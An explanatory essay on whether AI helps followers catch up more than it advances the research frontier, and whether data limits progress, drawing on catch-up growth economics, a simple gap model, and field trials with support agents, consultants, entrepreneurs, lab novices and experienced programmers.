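# Whether AI speeds up frontier research as much as catching up, and whether data sets the limit

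## The two questions and a simple model of them

AI can speed up research in two ways. It can pass on what experts already know to people who do not, which economists call diffusion. It can also help with discovery, or finding something nobody yet knows. Diffusion helps followers, meaning people, laboratories or countries behind the best in their field (much of the literature calls them "laggards"). Discovery moves the frontier, which is the best result, skill or model anyone has reached, so it also helps those already in front.

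Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on the balance between discovery and catching up. Many of them rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better systems, which then do research even faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes this loop and leaves open whether it would keep accelerating or die out. The loop needs AI that is good at discovery, because AI that only spread known methods would have little left to do once it had brought the weaker laboratories closer to the stronger ones.

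Two claims give reasons to expect less from the loop. One, the diffusion claim, is that AI mainly spreads existing knowledge and therefore helps followers more than the frontier. The economist Joshua Gans describes synthesising and recombining existing knowledge as a key feature of current systems. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* goes further, arguing that on work that generates new knowledge, AI is "far less helpful" and the user's own expertise decides whether it helps at all. Such descriptions of current AI systems go out of date quickly.

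The data claim is that a shortage of data limits progress more than a shortage of research effort does. The data frontier is the most that a model or a field can learn from data that already exist or that somebody can afford to collect. Research speedup is how many times faster research progresses with AI than without it. It differs from the time saved on single tasks, because a scientist who writes code in half the time may still wait three weeks for the experiment. If a field is close to its data frontier, a large research speedup may change little.

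### How developers make a language model

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers on a very large body of text and code. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text or code it has not seen. It is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct fragment, so lower is better and a perfect predictor would score zero.

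The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A reinforcement learning environment is one such task with automatic scoring, for example a broken piece of software and the tests a repaired version must pass. Pretraining draws largely on text that people have already written. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts, but somebody still has to build the environments and make sure the scoring rewards the right behaviour.

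Data, computation and research effort are separate inputs to AI progress. Data are the text, code, examples and environments that a model learns from. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. Research effort is the work that people or AI systems do to find better designs, training methods and data. In practice, the inputs depend on one another. Laboratories spend most of their computation on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a laboratory with faster researchers could run short of chips to test their ideas.

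Successful research produces a compute efficiency gain, the factor by which the training computation needed to reach the same result falls. Epoch AI calculates "effective compute" by multiplying this gain by the computation actually used. If a laboratory's methods become three times as efficient, it can use its existing chips to train a model that would previously have needed three times as many. Catch-up efficiency is the yearly fall in the computation needed to match a capability that already exists. The essay's best guess is a factor of about ten a year, with an 80% range from two to fifty, though its author acknowledges that the underlying data are poor.

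Catch-up efficiency can be high while the frontier barely advances. The clearest case is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training computation, a reduction of more than thirtyfold. But distillation does not give a developer a model better than the best existing teacher. According to a note in the same essay, it reduces the computation needed for known capabilities without making higher ones possible at the largest training budget.

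Distillation is one use of synthetic data, which is training data produced by models rather than people. Better data may account for most of the recent efficiency gains. Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view, which points to the shift from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at particular tasks. If Millidge is right, the data supply depends partly on research effort, and a laboratory that runs short can sometimes make more. A laboratory can also get further with the same data if its models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they need less data to acquire a skill.

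### The economics of catching up

The diffusion claim has a precursor in economic history. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that a country's backwardness may make it industrialise differently from an advanced country, including at a different speed. Later economists built on the idea that backwardness can be an advantage, because a latecomer can adopt machines and methods that others have already invented and so improve faster than the leader, which has to invent new ones.

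The advantage does not guarantee catching up. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2002) offers one explanation for why catching up stalls. In its model, managers both adapt technology from the frontier and innovate, and choosing highly skilled managers matters more for innovation than for adaptation. Far from the frontier, a country can do well with heavy investment, large old firms and long-standing business relationships. Closer to the frontier, it has to switch to younger firms and stricter selection, and a country that cannot make the switch never converges. On this account, help with imitation is worth most to those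 furthest behind.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, put the advantage of backwardness into an equation. Let q be the follower's technology as a share of the frontier's. A unit of effort spent on adoption brings in new technology at the rate θq^(−ε). Here θ is "absorptive capacity", which covers schooling, management and openness to ideas from abroad, and ε is a positive number that sets how strongly distance helps. The smaller q is, the more each unit of effort achieves. A country that grows more slowly than the frontier therefore falls back until adoption has become easy enough for it to keep pace, and a country that grows faster uses up its advantage. In the long run both grow at the same rate, and q settles at

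q* = [θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g_W))]^(1/ε)

where β is the chance that a firm keeps its profits, π the profit per product, Γ the cost of adoption effort, ρ the impatience of households and g_W the growth rate of the frontier.

With the values that Acemoglu and colleagues use to draw their diagram, the follower is at about 55% of the frontier. Doubling the frontier's growth rate alone lowers that to 36%. Doubling absorptive capacity as well raises it to 68%. AI could plausibly raise both, so we can't tell from the theory alone whom it favours. The three economists also warn that AI tuned to the needs of rich economies may suit poor ones badly and widen the gap between them.

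Besides absorptive capacity, it also matters which parts of the work AI does. Clancy's *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?* treats an invention as a set of sub-problems. Experts can solve the ones in their speciality, while novices can solve few of any kind. If AI solves the sub-problems that experts already handle well, novices catch up and experts gain little. If AI solves the ones that experts find hard, both groups gain, but novices remain stuck on the rest and the gap may grow.

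Evidence from before the current AI systems fits both halves of this. From 1972, satellite images gave mining companies a cheap way to spot the geology associated with gold. Clancy reviews a study by Nagaraj, which found that small newcomers gained proportionally more than established firms where regulation and other barriers to exploration were low or moderate. In the quarter of the land where those barriers were highest, newcomers gained nothing, while established firms still found more gold. Tranchero found a similar advantage in judgement among experienced companies in drug discovery. About 85% of reported links between a gene and a disease failed to replicate. Companies in general filed extra patents on the false links, but those that had published research on the gene did not. Clancy suspects that experts may gain more from AI than novices where AI has little to learn from, including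 at the cutting edge, where nobody has yet written up the experiments.

Charter's *Who does AI help the most*, a review of studies of office work, draws a related distinction. Most studies find larger gains for less skilled workers, typically on tasks where the AI's output is close to the finished product. The exceptions tend to involve AI advice that the worker has to judge before acting on it.

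Forecasters have begun to study AI itself using the economics of catching up. Epoch AI considers laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' computation and finds three ways for them to keep up: innovate faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only faster innovation can put a follower ahead of the leaders. Epoch AI's central condition for narrowing the gap is that a method must help followers more than leaders, because one that saves everyone the same share of computation leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Epoch AI judges that training on the leaders' outputs narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. It also expects leaders to benefit from running more copies of the best AI systems on their own research, which would widen the gap.

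Coefficient Giving applies the reasoning to countries. It assumes that AI speeds up growth in frontier economies and that poorer economies get the same boost after a lag. The lag arises because firms automate a task once a machine is cheaper than a worker, which happens later where wages are low and machines are expensive. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour as they do at the frontier, and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. In the essay's central scenario, a lag of that length leaves average incomes in the developing world at the end of the transition at about a fifth of what they would have been without it.

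### A model of the gap

A small model makes these arguments easier to compare. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let one unit be the distance that the frontier covers in a month at its present speed. The frontier grows at rate g. A follower makes discoveries of its own at rate h and, through diffusion, closes a fraction f of the gap each month. If D is the gap, then

dD/dt = g − h − fD

and the gap stops changing at D = (g − h)/f. With g = 1, h = 0.4 and f = 0.1, the follower settles 6 units behind. At that distance diffusion brings in 0.6 units a month, the follower's own work adds 0.4, and the total matches the frontier's speed. Dividing the distance by g turns it into time, in this case 6 months.

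| What AI speeds up | g | h | f | Steady gap in units | Steady gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| Diffusion only | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Discovery, for leader and follower alike | 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 12 | 6 |
| Discovery at the frontier only | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 | 8 |
| Discovery for both, and diffusion | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 | 3 |

In its pure form, the diffusion claim is that AI doubles only f. The frontier keeps its old speed, and the follower ends up 3 months behind instead of 6. If AI speeds up everyone's discoveries equally, the lag stays at 6 months but the distance doubles. Coefficient Giving's essay compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France reaching a downhill stretch, where the time between them stays the same but the road between them lengthens. If AI speeds up only the frontier, the follower falls further behind in both time and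 distance.

If all three rates double, the lag falls to 3 months, as it does under pure diffusion, but the frontier also moves twice as fast. This is the most misleading case, because anyone who tracked only the lag would conclude that AI had helped followers and done nothing for discovery.

The choice of unit therefore matters when people report how far behind a laboratory is. Analysts often measure the distance with a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI has one called the ECI, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one called the AECI. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the best open models, whose weights can be downloaded, four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. Followers can make a great deal of progress while such a lag stays steady. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, predicts that open models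 will remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Even a lag in months has two meanings. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal in a steady state but differ after a change of speed. In the model with f = 0.1, the gap takes about seven months to move halfway to its new steady value. If AI suddenly doubled the rate of discovery at the frontier and did nothing for the follower, then five months later the backward-looking gap would have shrunk from 6 months to 5, because the follower would still be catching up with what the frontier did before it accelerated. The forward-looking gap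 would already be 6.4 months, and both would be heading towards 8. The backward-looking gap can therefore shrink for part of a year while the leader is pulling away.

The model also assumes that being ahead does not make a leader faster. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, drops that assumption. It simulates two blocs competing over artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task a person can. In some simulations, diffusion erodes an early lead. In others, better AI leads to wider use, more investment and still better AI, and once this feedback passes a threshold, a modest lead grows into dominance. The small model has a similar threshold. If each unit of lead adds an amount k to the leader's speed, the gap closes at the rate f − k instead of f. Setting k to 0.05 doubles the steady gap from 6 units to 12. Once k reaches 0.1, no steady gap exists and the lead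 grows without limit, even though diffusion continues.

### Adding a data limit

So far, only research speed has determined how fast the frontier moves. To represent the claim that data sets the limit, let growth at the frontier be the smaller of two numbers, research speed and data supply. Suppose research speed is 1 and data supply is 1.2. Research is then the limit, and growth is 1. If AI doubles research speed to 2, growth rises by only 20%, to 1.2, and further research speedups would not raise it at all.

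A follower avoids this limit if it learns from data that already exist, by reading published papers, running released code and training on the outputs of stronger models. If AI doubles the follower's own discoveries too, from 0.4 to 0.8, and f stays at 0.1, the steady gap falls from 6 units to 4, or from 6 months to about 3.3. The follower gains on the leader even though both received the same research speedup and diffusion became no faster. A narrowing gap is therefore weak evidence for the diffusion claim unless other evidence rules out a data limit.

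A strict minimum overstates how tightly data limits any real field. Some data shortages arise because text runs out and others because experiments take years, and research can ease some of them by producing synthetic data or models that need less data. If AI raised the data supply from 1.2 to 1.8 while it doubled research speed, growth at the frontier would rise by 80% instead of 20%. Much of the dispute over the data claim is about how much AI would increase the data supply.

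### Evidence that would tell the cases apart

The speed of the frontier is the most informative and the hardest thing to measure. Under pure diffusion, that speed does not change while followers catch up. For individual workers, a useful study would give the same tool to beginners and leading experts, preferably at random, and measure both the quality of their work and the time it takes. Even a large gain for experts on routine tasks would not show that AI speeds up discovery. Showing that would require new results, produced at a higher rate than people reached without AI.

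For laboratories, the gap needs to be measured in both index points and months, over a period long enough for any sudden change to take full effect. The comparison also has to account for computation. A follower that loses access to chips will fall behind however much AI helps its researchers, and a leader that doubles its stock of chips may speed up for reasons unrelated to AI help.

Testing the claim that data sets the limit requires comparisons that improve either the data or the model design while keeping the other fixed. If the claim is right, AI should speed up progress most in fields where a computer can easily check each attempt, and least in fields where every new observation needs a patient, a telescope or a laboratory.

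A stalled frontier would not be enough to confirm that data sets the limit, because a shortage of computation can produce the same stall. Some innovations give their full benefit only in large training runs. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design called the LSTM at a scale of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A laboratory with thousands of AI researchers and no additional chips might never find out which of its new ideas work much better at large scale, however much data it had.

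## Support agents, consultants and laboratory novices

The best evidence that AI passes expert knowledge to less skilled people comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what had gone wrong. The company gave some agents an AI assistant that suggested replies and links to technical documents during the chat. Agents could use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

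The company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly during the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people ran the training sessions and the budget capped the number of users, so members of the same team got access at different times. On an average team, 5% of agents had it in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate the assistant's effect with the equation

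y_it = δ_t + α_i + βAI_it + γX_it + ε_it

where y_it is the number of problems that agent i resolved per hour in month t. The term δ_t captures anything that affected everybody that month, such as tax season, α_i captures the agent's lasting ability, and X_it captures time in the job. AI_it changes from 0 to 1 when the agent gets the assistant, so β is the effect of having it. The last term is whatever remains unexplained. Managers decided who went first, which makes this weaker evidence than a random draw. However, the company had earlier run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, and those who got the assistant then showed similar gains.

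The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by an estimated 0.30 (β), a 15% gain on the earlier average of 1.97. The fifth of agents with the weakest earlier records gained 36%. The top fifth handled slightly more chats per hour but did not resolve significantly more problems, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a rate that took agents without it eight to ten months to reach.

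### What the assistant passed on

The firm that supplied the assistant took OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and trained it further on past support chats. The chats had labels for whether the agent had solved the problem and how long that took, and the firm gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents do many things they would struggle to write down as rules, such as knowing when to ask another question before proposing a solution. A model trained on their chats can pick up some of these habits and suggest them to a beginner at the right moment.

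Two further results fit this account. After the rollout, weaker agents changed their writing more than strong ones did, and the similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this as suggestive only, because the mix of customers' questions could also have changed. Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When software failures cut off its suggestions for minutes or hours, those who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had usually ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement.

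The same mechanism helps explain why the best agents gained so little. Many of the suggestions they saw were versions of what they already did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted them, or made it easy to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Even so, top agents came to follow the suggestions more often, at the same pace as everyone else. This could eventually hurt weaker agents too, because the supplier trains later versions on top agents' chats. If top agents work out fewer new solutions, later versions will have fewer to pass on. The assistant therefore sped up diffusion at some risk of slowing discovery. The researchers found no sign of such harm during the study. Agents who joined late, and so used a newer version, gained as much in their first month as those who had joined early.

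People with nobody better to learn from may still gain something from AI. Even an excellent agent has seen some kinds of problem only a few times, and colleagues may have seen them often. Among problems that were equally common across the company, the assistant cut chat time by 15% on the ones an individual agent had met least and by 10% on the ones the agent had met most. A laboratory at the frontier could benefit in the same way if its researchers each know things that the others do not. Problems resolved per hour is also a poor measure of discovery, because a new solution counts the same as a repeated one. And this assistant, which was built on GPT-3, learned mostly by imitation. Reinforcement learning can in principle lead a model to methods that nobody showed it, and we can't infer from this study how much experts would gain from that.

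A lack of data limited the assistant directly, since it offered no suggestions on topics with too few past chats. Among the topics it covered, it cut the time agents spent by about 10% on the two most common, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. The gain was smaller on common topics because agents already knew how to handle them, and on the rarest because the model had few examples.

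The study covers one company with a fairly stable product, and gains elsewhere may be smaller. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), a review by the United Nations labour agency, finds that workers report saving a few per cent of their working hours.

### Consultants on both sides of the model's limits

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied people with much more training, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which accepts about 1% of applicants. The paper came out in *Organization Science* in 2026, but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. After everyone did a warm-up task without AI, the researchers randomly gave them no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to using it well. The "frontier" in the title is the uneven boundary of what the AI can do,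 not the best result anyone has reached.

About half of the consultants did 18 tasks in launching a new shoe, from proposing ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI scored the AI users' answers about 30% higher than the control group's, and 34% higher for those who had also received the introduction.

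According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), consultants who scored in the lower half on the warm-up improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%. These figures compare people who had AI with their own earlier scores, so some of the difference is probably luck, since people who score badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect among the support agents and found no strong evidence of it.

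Still, consultants in the upper half gained something, unlike the best support agents. GPT-4 had learned from a vast range of text, so it may have offered ideas that were new even to a strong consultant, while the support assistant mostly offered the habits of colleagues. The comparison is loose because the upper half includes many consultants well below the best.

The remaining consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and a set of interview notes with details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. The evidence that the introduction reduced accuracy is fairly weak. Graders who did not know the right answer also rated the recommendations for clarity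 and coherence. They scored those written with AI 18% to 25% higher, and AI recommendations still scored higher when only wrong answers were compared.

These consultants did this kind of work regularly and did not have to rely on GPT-4, but they still did worse. The result comes from a single case, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail without careful guidance. It shows that AI can mislead skilled people on familiar work, but not how often this happens.

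### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), Otis, Clarke and colleagues found the opposite pattern to the support study. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp, while the other half received ordinary business training guides. The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions and explained how to carry them out. The trial ran from May to November 2023, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

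On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. It made results nearly 10% worse for businesses that had started below the median, and may have improved them by more than 15% for those that had started above it. The loss is better established than the gain. In the 2024 version of the paper, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance was 0.7% for the weaker businesses and 7% for the stronger ones. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, with a probability of 1.3%.

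In 2024 the researchers thought that weaker owners had lost out because they asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, they attribute the difference in results to which suggestions the owners acted on, since both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, weaker owners more often chose generic measures such as cutting prices or paying for advertising, which can reduce profit without solving the underlying problem. Stronger owners more often adapted the advice to their own business. One arranged backup power for blackouts, and another added gaming accessories to an internet café.

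This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effects, because the researchers assigned the adviser at random but the owners chose which advice to follow. A weak business may also have less money for a tailored change and be less able to recover from a mistake, however good its owner's judgement.

### When the user has to judge the advice

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a way to reconcile these results. It defines "judgement burden" as the expertise and effort people need to tell good AI output from bad before they use it. The burden depends on how much output quality varies and on who is responsible for checking it. Weaker users gain most when an AI system reliably supplies the expertise they lack. When quality varies and users have to judge the output themselves, people who already know the subject do better, and the gap between them and weaker users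 can widen.

The explanation fits the three experiments fairly well. The support assistant had learned from chats with known outcomes and made no suggestion where it had too little data. GPT-4 was reliable on the shoe tasks but misleading on the brand case. The Kenyan owners received a steady supply of mixed-quality suggestions and had no one to tell them which ones suited their business. A human coach would take over part of that judging. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that some evidence supports adding coaches, and that people need "expertise as a complement to AI access".

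Dang and Nguyen's own evidence comes from a first-year economics course in Britain. For half of the course, a lecturer used AI to turn the course documents into podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides, and a tutor checked everything before students saw it. Compared with the other half of the course and the year before, exam marks were 2.34 points higher out of 50. About three-quarters of that gain came from the lowest fifth of marks. The explanation predicts this pattern, but no students received the same material unchecked. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge that any helpful new material could have had a similar effect. Students may also have moved revision time to the half with the new material.

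A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Dang and Nguyen cite, comes closer to isolating how people use the AI. High-school students with unrestricted GPT-4 did better in mathematics practice but worse in a later exam without it. A version with safeguards for learning largely avoided the harm. However, the students may have done worse because they let the AI do the work, which is a different problem from failing to spot its mistakes.

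In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 Argentine adults diagnosed a business problem from several documents. Half could use an assistant running on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. The task needed no specialist or company knowledge, so the assistant could supply most of what the less educated participants lacked. The more educated participants still used it somewhat better, for example by writing more detailed requests.

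Participants then answered further questions about the same problem without the assistant. Among those who had used AI earlier, the gap between education groups was 0.200 standard deviations. The less educated kept a small part of their gain, but most of it had depended on having the AI. Like the support agents during software failures, participants seem to have learned more when they engaged with the work. Heavy use of the assistant led to good scores on the main task whether or not people put in much effort themselves, but to substantially higher scores on the later questions only when they put in that effort.

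Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, raise a harder problem for the explanation. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work, using either the free version of ChatGPT or ordinary resources. ChatGPT raised the average exam score. Students gained more if they were better at prompting the AI and checking its answers, but neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted the gain. Those who were poor at using AI gained little or did worse. If this holds more widely, judging AI output is partly a separate skill, which an expert in a subject may lack. The result needs repeating on another subject, because people who are good at using language models may also be unusually interested in how the models work.

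### Novices in a laboratory

The explanation predicts large gains for novices only if the AI can supply what they are missing. Laboratory work is a demanding test because much of the skill lies in handling materials and equipment. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked on biology tasks without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, had only internet access, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

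AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the main sequence of tasks. Four people (5.2%) completed it in the AI group and five (6.6%) in the internet group, so few that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Further analysis suggested that AI helped modestly, mainly by getting people further through the tasks.

The result is consistent with the explanation but does not test all of it. Every participant was a novice, so the trial can't show whether experts would have gained more or less. It does suggest that the missing expertise has to be in the model's training data, a condition that the phrase "judgement burden" leaves out. Customer support agents work through chat, so a model trained on their chats has seen nearly all of what a good agent does. Written protocols and papers record much less of what a good laboratory worker does. Hong and colleagues similarly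 say that standard biology tests for AI do not capture hands-on skill. Even with perfect judgement, the novices could not have got advice that the models could not give. For work of this kind, a shortage of suitable data can hold back diffusion as well as discovery.

### How far these results apply to newer models

| Study | Time of trial | AI | Less skilled or educated | More skilled or educated |
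|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 2020–21 | GPT-3, trained further on support chats | 36% more problems resolved per hour | No significant change, slightly lower quality |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, shoe tasks | 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% improvement | 11% improvement |
| Otis and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4 | Nearly 10% worse | Possibly over 15% better |
| Hong and colleagues | 2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 | No significant difference in completion | Not tested |
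| Cruces and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Gain of 1.24 standard deviations | Gain of 0.83 standard deviations |

All five trials ended before 2026, and the strongest evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers comes from the oldest model. The support assistant was in use two years before ChatGPT appeared, so its average gain of 15% is a poor forecast of how much a current model would help the same agents.

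Results about what a model cannot do go out of date fastest. Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that a new model can bring any given task within reach. In both their brand case and the Argentine problem, participants had to combine several sources to find out what was wrong with a business. GPT-4 led many consultants to the wrong answer on the brand case in 2023, while GPT-4.1 raised the scores of both education groups on the Argentine problem in 2025. The two tasks differed in difficulty and in who did them, so the comparison is only an indication of how quickly models become able to do new tasks. The need for judgement may last longer than any particular failure, because people can give a better model harder work, on which its mistakes are harder to notice.

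Better AI doesn't necessarily narrow gaps steadily either. Cruces and colleagues point to a 2026 model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality can rise and fall as AI improves. The result depends on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at the others. As with Clancy's sub-problems, the gap depends on who is best at the work that AI leaves to people.

Studies of programming conflict on whether AI helps novices or experts more. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 software developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average and helped less experienced developers more. They also cite Daniotti and colleagues, who examined data on more than 160,000 developers and found that experienced ones made most of the gains, while those early in their careers benefited little. Neither result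 fits easily with a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed expert programmers.

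## Experienced programmers working on their own code

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial in which AI slowed expert programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 open-source developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Few people knew this code better, so the trial tested whether AI helps people who have little left to learn from others. It did not test discovery, since the work was mostly ordinary fixes and new features.

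The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Earlier field studies mostly counted lines of code or completed changes, and those counts can rise without more work getting done, for example if AI writes the same function at greater length. Fixing the list of tasks in advance largely avoided this problem.

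Becker and colleagues measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. Beforehand, the developers expected −24%. Afterwards, they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The plain averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% corrects for that. Outside experts did worse than the developers, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

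With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is stronger, because they would have been off by 22 percentage points even if AI had added only 2% to the time.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. They warn that this part of the analysis is speculative because it splits a small trial into even smaller groups.

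Two of the five causes concern expertise, and one of these is familiarity with the code. AI slowed developers more on tasks they rated themselves expert in and on tasks they could do from memory. It was more useful where they knew less. One developer, using a feature of a version-control tool for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours, and another learned from it about a testing function in the project's own code. The support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study likewise gained most on the problems they had seen least often.

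The other is unwritten knowledge. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of how the program handled older data, but the model didn't have that information. Maintainers know many such facts, and explaining them to a model takes time. The lack of data that held back the laboratory novices' AI is therefore also a problem in software, even though software development leaves an unusually full written record.

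High standards made both problems worse. Three-quarters of the developers read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In early tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A less demanding project could have used more of that work without changes.

Two other causes have more to do with the tools of early 2025. The models were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the results and solving it by hand. The models also performed poorly on large, complicated projects, sometimes editing unrelated parts of the code. Becker and colleagues expected that faster and more reliable models could speed up the same developers on the same projects.

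Better models can also weaken the causes related to expertise, because a model that reads more of a project can work out some of its unwritten rules. But it still can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down and that can't be inferred from the code.

The fifth cause was the developers' optimism about AI. They could have stopped using it whenever it slowed them down, but they thought it was helping. Better tools alone do not remove this cause, because people can misjudge a useful tool as easily as a useless one.

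### The follow-up and what replaced the trial

In a second experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. For those ten, AI now cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% saving, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and younger projects, where the first trial's analysis would suggest larger gains, but the two intervals overlap too much to show that AI helped the two groups differently.

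METR considers both estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and three others that take two hours each with or without AI. AI would cut the total from 26 hours to 8, but the trial would find no saving if the developer withheld the 20-hour task.

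Some of the reluctance may have been due to METR lowering the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or switched to other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

The 19% slowdown was the effect of early 2025 models on a particular group of experts, and it is not evidence about current models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially, though this kind of trial can no longer show by how much.

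METR has since tried a different design. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, or further training, an AI model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everybody had AI and METR chose the task, participants had no reason to refuse to take part and couldn't withhold tasks. But the pilot compared two models on only one task. It didn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI, so its result doesn't update the 19% figure.

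### Do novices or experienced programmers gain more?

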